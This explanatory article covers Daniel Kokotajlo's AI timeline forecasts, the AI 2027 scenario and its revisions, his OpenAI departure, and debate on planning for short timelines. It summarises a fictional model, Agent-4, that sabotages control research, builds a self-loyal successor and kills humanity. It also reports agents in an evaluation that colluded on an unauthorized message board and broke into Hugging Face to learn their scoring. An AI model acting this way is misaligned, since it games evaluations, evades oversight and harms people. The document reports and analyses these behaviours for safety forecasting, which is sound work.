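# Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project on planning safety strategy for short timelines

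## Who is Daniel Kokotajlo, and why did he come to expect AGI this decade?

Daniel Kokotajlo is a researcher who forecasts the development of artificial intelligence. He studied philosophy at Notre Dame and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, then worked in OpenAI's governance division from 2022 to 2024. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The group's best-known work is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems overtake human researchers within about three years. In July 2026 it published a recommended plan, AI 2040: Plan A. Kokotajlo thinks people working on AI safety should plan for machines to match the best human experts within a few years.

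That position combines a forecast of when such machines will arrive, a strategic judgment about which arrival dates deserve the most preparation, and policies for governments and companies. The strategic judgment is separate from the forecast because people sensibly prepare for events they think probably won't happen. A reader may also accept Kokotajlo's forecast while rejecting his policies, or the reverse.

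### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions, and the AI Futures Project uses a demanding one: AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group calls this "top-expert-dominating AI". Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the period from full automation of coding or AI research to superintelligence. A person's timelines are the probabilities they assign to AGI, or some other milestone, arriving at various dates. Short timelines put much of the probability on the next few years.

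People usually boil such a spread of probabilities down to a single date, and there are two common ways of doing it. The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks it 50% likely that the milestone has been reached. The modal year is the single most likely year. An invented forecast shows how far apart they can lie:

| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
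| 2027 | 16% | 22% |
| 2028 | 13% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 73% |
| After 2035, or never | 27% | 100% |

This forecaster's modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, is 2027. But they give a 78% chance that 2027 will end without AGI, and their median, the year when the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2030. The median is later than the mode because AGI cannot arrive in the past, while the later possibilities stretch over decades. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, complained in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that newspapers had compared modes with medians when reporting on the group.

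### From 2070 to 2027

In the same post, Lifland reconstructed how Kokotajlo's median had changed. Kokotajlo began following AI around 2013, but Lifland found no numbers from before 2018.

| Date of forecast | Median | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Lifland's later inference from a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040, which Kokotajlo had entered on the forecasting site Metaculus |
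| Early 2020 | About 2050 | The same kind of inference, from 40% by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Kokotajlo's statement at the time, about a "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Kokotajlo's recollection in late 2022 |
| Late 2022 to end of 2024 | 2027 | Several statements by Kokotajlo, some made at the time |

The largest well-dated step, a twenty-year shift within 2020, is also the least certain. A 40% chance by 2040 fits a median of 2045 about as well as one of 2060. In *How can I bet on short timelines*, the November 2020 post behind the next figure, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of reaching a point of no return by 2030. This is roughly the moment after which people can no longer do much about how AI turns out, and it could come before AGI. He also argued there, in passing, for acting as if short timelines were likelier than they are. His timelines certainly shortened, but the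 size of the early steps is uncertain. His own public account is close to Lifland's. He told the New York Times in June 2024 that he had once expected AGI by 2050 and now saw a 50% chance by 2027, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'*. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%.

### The arguments behind the change

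Much of the early reasoning concerned compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built a two-stage forecasting framework. The forecaster first assigns probabilities to different amounts of compute that might be enough to train transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) using 2020 methods. The forecaster then projects how soon cheaper hardware, larger budgets and better algorithms will put each amount within reach, treating better algorithms as reducing the compute needed. Kokotajlo spent months trying other settings in Cotra's spreadsheet and found that the biggest source of their disagreement was the first stage.

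In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) turned that disagreement into a thought experiment. Twelve OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of a trillion. In the story, a "Compute Fairy" visits in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster. DeepMind actually used about 10^23 operations to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, but in the story it uses 10^35. OpenAI scales up the training of GPT-3 by the same factor. Kokotajlo asks how likely it is that somebody would build transformative AI within five years.

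Nobody expected a trillionfold jump in compute soon, and Kokotajlo denied in his reply to *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute* that his argument assumed one. The thought experiment only settles where the probability lies in Cotra's first stage. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a trillion times more compute would be enough, and spreads that probability evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude. Each tenfold gain in compute, or in algorithms that save compute, then adds almost seven percentage points, and six such gains bring the total to 40%. With budgets growing and algorithms improving quickly, a good part of the probability falls within a decade or two. A reader who thinks that even a trillion times more compute would probably not be enough gets a much flatter curve and much later dates.

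The 80% figure is the weak point. Kokotajlo vividly described what companies could build with so much compute, but conceded that he had hardly argued in the post that the results would be transformative. His fuller case rested on extrapolating the performance of GPT models, which had improved along a steady trend over about five orders of magnitude. He granted that the trend might level off, as had arguably happened with an older type of neural network. Even if it continues, someone still has to determine what point on it corresponds to doing an expert's job.

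His second argument was that he could not find a crucial ability missing from the AI systems he had predicted for 2026. In a December 2022 note on his essay about the years to 2026, he asked readers to name any ability crucial to speeding up AI research, or to an AI takeover, that those systems would lack even in a weak but fast-improving form. If there is none, AI only needs to improve along existing lines, which tends to be quicker than inventing something new. This is a reasonable argument, but an ability can stay too weak to rely on for a long time, and a list drawn up in advance may leave out whatever turns out to be hard. Kokotajlo added that most of his recent shift toward earlier dates came from public information, which outsiders could also weigh, rather than from what he had seen inside OpenAI.

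*AI Timelines*, an exchange from November 2023, gives three median forecasts of how long it would take until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra said 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch said 40. Each had spent hundreds of hours on the subject, so the tenfold spread suggests that forecasts based on the public evidence of 2023 depended mostly on judgment. Over the following year, AI progress was somewhat slower than Kokotajlo had sketched and much faster than Erdil's median path.

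### "What 2026 looks like"

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests mostly on one essay, *What 2026 looks like*. He published it in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT's release, while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year. He observed that most stories are instead built backward from a chosen ending, which is not how real events unfold. His method required him to make up a lot, and he said he fully expected events to diverge from the story quickly.

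They diverged less than he expected. In 2026 he went through the essay with the editor Clara Collier, and the outcomes below come mainly from that interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). The date of the export controls comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

| Prediction, and the year he set it in | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls (2024) | The US restricted exports in late 2022 | Hit, with the date too late |
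| New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | Factories ran late and the shortage worsened, above all for memory | Miss |
| Progress comes from letting models run longer, in structured groups, more than from size (2025) | Models that reason at length and frameworks of cooperating agents spread | Hit |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy at expert level (2025), and the same game-based training yields useful assistants (2026) | An AI called Cicero played well in 2022; useful agents came from training on math, coding and web research | Miss on date and route |
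| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into ideological territories (2026) | No such split | Miss |
| AI assistants do serious economic work, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots (2026) | Both happened, with more users than he expected | Hit |

Kokotajlo admitted to Collier that he was probably wrong about propaganda, but added that the people who could measure its effects do not publish their data.

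Jonny Spicer made a more systematic check in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). He extracted 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, and his yearly scores add up to 19 fully right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong. The share that was fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. Technical predictions were more accurate than predictions about society. The totals are rough, because Spicer spent about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and revised several scores after showing them to Lifland. He and Collier also disagree about Kokotajlo's prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. Spicer ranked it among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions, while Collier marked it as an error because companies did train some.

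When Collier asked how far this record should move a skeptic toward believing AI 2027, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He said AI 2027 looks fewer years ahead but covers more technological transitions, including an intelligence explosion in which AI speeds up its own development.

Kokotajlo's own note of December 2022 gives a stronger reason for caution. In it he complained that readers who expected AGI in twenty years or more had found the story plausible without noticing where it was heading. If people with such different timelines could all accept the same account of 2022 to 2026, its accuracy does little to show whose timeline is right, though it counts heavily against those who thought in 2021 that language models were a toy. The chapter on 2027 would separate a median of 2029 from one of 2045, but Kokotajlo never finished his draft. In that chapter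 AI systems take over, and superintelligence and its consequences follow by about 2029. He held it back because he found takeover difficult to write about, so the essay that people have scored ends before AGI arrives.

The error about chip factories also matters for what comes after AGI, since the speed of a takeoff depends partly on how fast people or machines can build things. Kokotajlo accepts the error but rejects Collier's suggestion that forecasters like him generally underestimate how slowly things change in the physical world. He points out that AI spread through society faster than he had written.

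### OpenAI and the exit agreement

Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI included scenario planning and AI forecasting. He had resigned by April 18, 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, a survey of that spring's departures. Kokotajlo (2026) said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that he also resigned so he could speak more freely about the industry.

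OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported these terms in May 2024, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. Employees had sixty days to sign, and OpenAI could also bar former staff from the sales where they could exchange their equity for cash, according to reporting collected in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*.

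Kokotajlo refused to sign. He estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, and press accounts later valued the equity at around $2 million. The confidentiality agreement from his hiring still applied, so refusing left him free to criticize the company but not to disclose its confidential information.

After Piper's report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known of the provision. Gizmodo reported that documents then leaked to Vox contained the threat and bore the signatures of Altman and other executives. On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also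 dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released most former staff from it, except where their agreements bound both sides.

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, six of them anonymous, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. They argued that AI companies know far more about the risks of their systems than they are required to disclose, and that confidentiality agreements silence the few people able to hold them to account. They added that ordinary whistleblower law covers illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on risk-related criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body,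 to allow open criticism as long as trade secrets are protected, and not to retaliate against staff who make confidential information public after other routes have failed. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI, but he offered little evidence in public. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from him in the Times article, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it.

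Kokotajlo then founded a nonprofit, Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc, which became the AI Futures Project. It gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Lifland, who ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, leads research there with Thomas Larsen. Larsen was previously at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean forecasts chip production, and Brendan Halstead works with Lifland on the group's forecasting model.

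## What did AI 2027 predict, and how have its authors' dates moved since?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 to the end of the decade. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, a method he had used in 2021, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it livelier.

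OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. At first its models mostly write code, and in early 2026 they help the company make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without them. By March 2027 they can do all of its coding, and a few months later they can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researchers. Each generation then speeds up work on the next. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Meanwhile China steals the leading American model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and the rivalry leads both countries to cut corners on safety.

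Faster coding alone would not produce such an acceleration. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, so making engineers twice as fast makes progress much less than twice as fast. In the scenario, AI partly overcomes this limit by acquiring "research taste", the skill of picking the experiments most worth running, and so makes more progress with the same chips. Much of the later argument about dates is about how large these effects are.

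The story splits in October 2027, when OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their newest model, Agent-4, has been undermining the research meant to keep it under control. A committee of executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because China is only months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and by 2030 the AIs no longer need people and kill them with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers and builds models whose reasoning people can read. The United States gets an obedient superintelligence controlled by a very small group of people. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first and added the more hopeful one afterward. They said the scenario was a forecast, not a recommendation.

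### The dates in order

When AI 2027 was published in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They have since also given dates for two milestones before AGI, the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher. The first is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is reached when such a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI.

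| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Median 2028 | Median 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | Median end of 2029 (August) | Median 2033 (July) |
| November 2025 | AGI | Median about 2030 | Median 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median December 2030 | Median January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 | Median early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | Median mid-2030 |
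| August–September 2026 | Automated AI research | 50% by end of 2028 | — |
| November 10, 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |
| November 27, 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | — |

Kokotajlo's December 2030 date for AGI is not comparable with his end-of-2028 date for automated research, a different milestone that should come first. Since August 2026, the group's published forecasts have also described what happens if companies go as fast as they technically can, with no deliberate slowdown. Before that, the authors were inconsistent about whether they assumed this.

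Kokotajlo had already moved his date from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, his main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic that AI would master the benchmarks some time before it could do the jobs those benchmarks resemble. That August he moved his date to the end of 2029 after talking to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose assessment he broadly shared. By November he thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

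### titotal's critique and a new model

In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of the two forecasting models behind the scenario. Both predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The first model extended a trend in time horizons, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An AI model's time horizon is the length of the coding tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The second estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and how long it would then take to close the gap between that benchmark and a real job.

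titotal particularly objected to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Lifland had thought this 45% likely. To see why it matters, suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months, after which the time horizon is infinite, however short it was at the start. A curve like that all but guarantees an early date, and titotal found no data to support it. titotal also objected that the authors had used their own judgment for RE-Bench in place of the fitted curve, and that a graph they had circulated did not represent their model.

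Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He conceded the point about the graph, withdrew one argument for superexponential growth and agreed that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model. The group paid titotal $500. But Lifland still defended superexponential growth at long time horizons, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He also defended using judgment where data are missing, and called the model the least bad one available. In a revised version, the medians for the superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, but the chance of one by the end of 2027 was still 25–40%, and more than 10% even with superexponential growth ruled out.

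The reply shows that 2027 was a serious possibility, which doesn't require a precise model. It gives much weaker support for using the model as evidence about any particular year, and Lifland agreed that the number of freely chosen settings was a reason to distrust the model. In July he moved his own median estimate for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

At the end of the year, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with a single one, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which runs from coding automation through research taste to superintelligence. It put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessors had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The group still adjusted the results by hand. Lifland put full coding automation about a year and a half later than the model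 did, and AGI a year and a half earlier because the model left out AI's help in designing and making chips.

### From time horizons to coding uplift

Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. He cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 after new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, kept up the fast recent growth. He also lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, based on how much one model, Opus 4.6, had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

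Nobody knows which time horizon is long enough to replace a software engineer. In August 2026 the group therefore added a measure with a clearer end point, coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of the model tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals:

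months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2x at the time, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives spring 2028. Other inputs give quite different dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months to go | Automated Coder arrives |
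|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | 20x | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | Autumn 2027 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 | Spring 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | Autumn 2028 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 | Early 2030 |

The 4x figure is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. The range from 1.04x to 1.2x comes from a METR study of developers at work. METR thinks its result is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound and suspected that the Anthropic employees' estimates were too high. Using 4x instead of 1.04x moves the forecast date for the Automated Coder by about two and a half years.

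The doubling time matters just as much, and the evidence for it is weaker. Uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest model at the time, was ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further to five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. The surveyed growth rate is unreliable if employees became more enthusiastic over those seven months, though exaggeration by a constant factor wouldn't affect it.

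A third method extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he had picked the inputs for every method, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their views. On September 30, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he would guess a 50% chance of AI companies automating the whole research process by the end of 2028.

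### Reality against the scenario

Another way to forecast is to measure how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, then stretch the rest of its timeline to match. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace by the end of 2025. At that rate, the takeoff, which the scenario fits into 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group raised its estimate of the pace to about 75% in July 2026 and gave a range of 70–90% in August.

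Results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. AI's speedup of software research, the measure closest to the scenario's mechanism, was about 17% of the prediction, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

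AI 2027's larger misses included its prediction that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects and made getting chips a priority. The group had seen no sign of this by August. It was about right on China's technical lag, which it had put at six months and later measured at four. The biggest numerical error was on public attention to AI, which did not rise in the survey the group had chosen to measure it. The group believes attention has grown and wonders whether it chose a poor measure, but agreed that readers with no other evidence should trust the survey over the group's impressions.

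AI misbehavior in 2026 was more serious than AI 2027 predicted. In the scenario's chapters on 2025 and 2026, the leading model flatters users and tells serious lies only in a few rigged demonstrations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Agent-4, an AI in the scenario, goes much further by scheming for its own long-term power, but the scenario contains no misbehavior on this scale before 2027. Kokotajlo told the senators that the agents had known the attack was outside their task, and that their scores on alignment tests had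 looked reasonable. He added that METR had been able to investigate only one of several such incidents, over six days on site.

### November 2026

Less than six weeks after the Senate hearing, Kokotajlo and his colleagues concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their most important new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team had spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, gaining roughly 29 points a year on a combined index of benchmarks instead of 15. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

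Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would be making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Because chips also limit research, this is a far larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In their August model, a 1.7x speedup by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings. When they reproduced the path of AI 2027 in the model, it reached 1.7x only around April 2027, as 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains. On this measure, reality was five months ahead of the scenario.

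They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. Keeping only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7x figure gave a median of February 2027. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending the speedups reported by Anthropic's employees gave mid-2028. The earliest of these dates depends most on METR's estimate being right.

There are reasons to doubt this result. Different analyses of the benchmarks put the acceleration between 1.1x and 2.9x, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4x, as Lorica notes. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check the benchmark curve but have little evidence for judging the 80% figure. The result is also hard to reconcile with the group's own grading, in which AI's speedup of research had lagged furthest behind the scenario.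 Either AI's contribution jumped within months or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and some of the acceleration would come from the chips. He also distrusts informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of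 its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3x, enough to make overall progress 10–12% faster. But GPT-5.2 is already a capable coding model, so the comparison leaves out the help it gave.

His objection about AGI is harder to answer. METR studied AI research, where computers can check many of the results, and its report contains no evidence that automated researchers would quickly learn every other kind of expert work. Even if the group is right about a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, its 35–65% probability of AGI before 2028 needs a further argument.

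Other forecasters moved their dates in the same direction, but not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thought people surprised by METR's report should have updated months earlier on what the companies were saying. In a conversation with the more skeptical Ege Erdil, published on November 27 by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027", but said it might also come in 2028 or 2029.

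## Does it make sense to plan for the worlds where AGI comes soonest?

A forecast alone doesn't settle which dates to prepare for. That also depends on leverage, which is how much good an effort does if AGI arrives at a given date, leaving aside how likely that date is. The weight a date deserves in somebody's plans is the product of the two:

weight of a date = probability of that date × leverage if AGI arrives then

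An AGI arrival date with a 20% chance deserves more attention than one with a 40% chance if the same effort would do three times as much good in the less likely case.

Whether work has more leverage on short or long timelines depends on the kind of work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, gives examples. A detailed plan for reducing risk with existing techniques is most useful if AGI arrives within a couple of years. Outreach to high-school students and backing a candidate for state office who may later reach national office are useful mainly if AGI takes much longer. Building up AI safety research in China also takes many years, and it matters more on long timelines because China is then more likely to lead.

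### Kokotajlo's question in 2020

Kokotajlo (2020), in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, asked readers of online forums whether he should act as if AGI were likelier to come soon than he really thought. He suspected so, because fewer people would have worked on safety by then, but he was very unsure how the considerations balanced. He then posted several answers of his own:

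| Consideration | Kokotajlo's reasoning in 2020 | Favors planning for |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Few people will have worked on safety if AGI comes soon. After a very long wait and a slump in AI, the field might lose credibility and shrink again. | Early or very late arrival |
| Knowing who will build it | If it came within seven years, he gave OpenAI 40%, DeepMind 20% and everyone else 40%. | Early arrival |
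| Existing influence | People worried about safety already worked at those two companies. Later, a less sympathetic company or a government might lead. | Early arrival |
| Disruption | A war, another catastrophe or a breakdown in public reasoning could leave people unable to steer AI. | Early arrival |
| Money | Savings and communities grow, but he didn't think money was the main shortage. | Later arrival, weakly |
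| Knowledge | People learn more over time, but if AGI is near they already know more about what it will look like. | Neither |

He added that the longer AGI took, the more likely it would be to come from Asia, and that he had far more contacts in the United States. His former boss shared a house with a top OpenAI researcher.

The claim about who would build AGI was the weakest. When a commenter asked why a trading firm or Facebook couldn't build it first, Kokotajlo admitted that he was mostly repeating what others had told him. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic the following year, so his point about existing influence held up better than his list of companies. But contacts inside a company don't guarantee influence over it, as his own resignation from OpenAI showed.

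Another commenter told Kokotajlo that his influence over AI looked negligible in both Asia and the West, and that little could be inferred from national trends about one person's prospects. Six years later, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee. His career is evidence that a young researcher may be able to do much more after several years of building a reputation, a consideration missing from his answers.

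In early 2026, the AI Futures Project made the more modest argument that people should be prepared because AGI and superintelligence might arrive soon, although nobody could confidently name the year. Its members had believed this in April 2025 and still did after moving their median forecasts later. The argument requires only a substantial chance of early arrival. It doesn't show that Kokotajlo was right to suggest in 2020 that early arrival deserves more weight than its probability alone would justify.

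### How much is the future worth at each date?

MacAskill and Taylor compare three worlds, in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, one of today's leading American AI companies does so first, governments have prepared little, and better software drives most of the takeoff. In the 2035 world, AI has had years to spread through the economy, and China may be ahead if it can make its own advanced chips. In the 2045 world, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead.

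Arguments about leverage often stop at how much an effort could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Forethought multiplies that reduction by the value of the future if no takeover happens, because avoiding a takeover does less good if a dictator or a pandemic ruins the future anyway. MacAskill and Taylor treat this value as the chance of reaching a near-best future. Each of them estimated it by multiplying four probabilities, every one of which assumes that the conditions above it have been met:

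| Condition | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls almost everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They reflect well and bargain successfully with others | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

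The 2035 product is 1.29 times the 2027 one for Taylor and 1.54 times for MacAskill, so they estimate that a future without AI takeover is worth 30–50% more on the 2035 timeline. The main problem with the 2027 timeline is concentrated power. Taylor estimates that the risk of a coup if the United States dominates is 22% on the 2027 timeline and 10% on the 2035 one. The value is lower on the 2045 timeline than on the 2035 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence.

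MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge that these numbers are guesses. Their absolute values differ almost fivefold, and they say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily rank 2027 first. They initially expected later arrival to be better but ended up much less sure. Their lasting contribution is the extra factor in the calculation, and anyone can use different numbers for it.

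By MacAskill and Taylor's numbers, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would exceed that, since there would be little time to train anyone else. They advise these people to focus on short timelines.

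Funders, by contrast, are advised to focus on dates closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are difficult to spend effectively within two years, whereas a longer wait leaves time to build organizations. If takeoff is slow, funders might also be able to hire large numbers of human-level AI workers for safety research. For people trying to improve a future without takeover, for example by preventing coups, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend focusing on timelines of more than ten years, because civilization is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has more time to prepare.

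When the note came out in January 2026, its 2027 scenario had 23 months left. By the end of November it had 13. Kokotajlo had raised his probability for 2027 in the meantime, but a newcomer could do less before the deadline. As an early date approaches, it can therefore become more likely while people have less chance to influence the outcome, especially if they still need training.

### Does a longer wait mean a faster takeoff?

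In 2020, Kokotajlo thought that takeoff would probably be faster if AGI came later. The world would have more computing hardware by then, so a new method could use a huge stock of chips at once. A long delay would also make it more likely that AGI had come from a sudden insight rather than steady improvement. He expected a fast takeoff to bring fewer warning shots (alarming but survivable incidents that persuade people to act), which he saw as humanity's best hope.

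Forethought instead expects an earlier intelligence explosion to be faster. AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories, and software can improve fastest. An explosion that needs only automated software research would therefore come sooner and move faster than one that also needs new factories. More generally, if each improvement in AI is hard to make, both the wait and the takeoff are longer.

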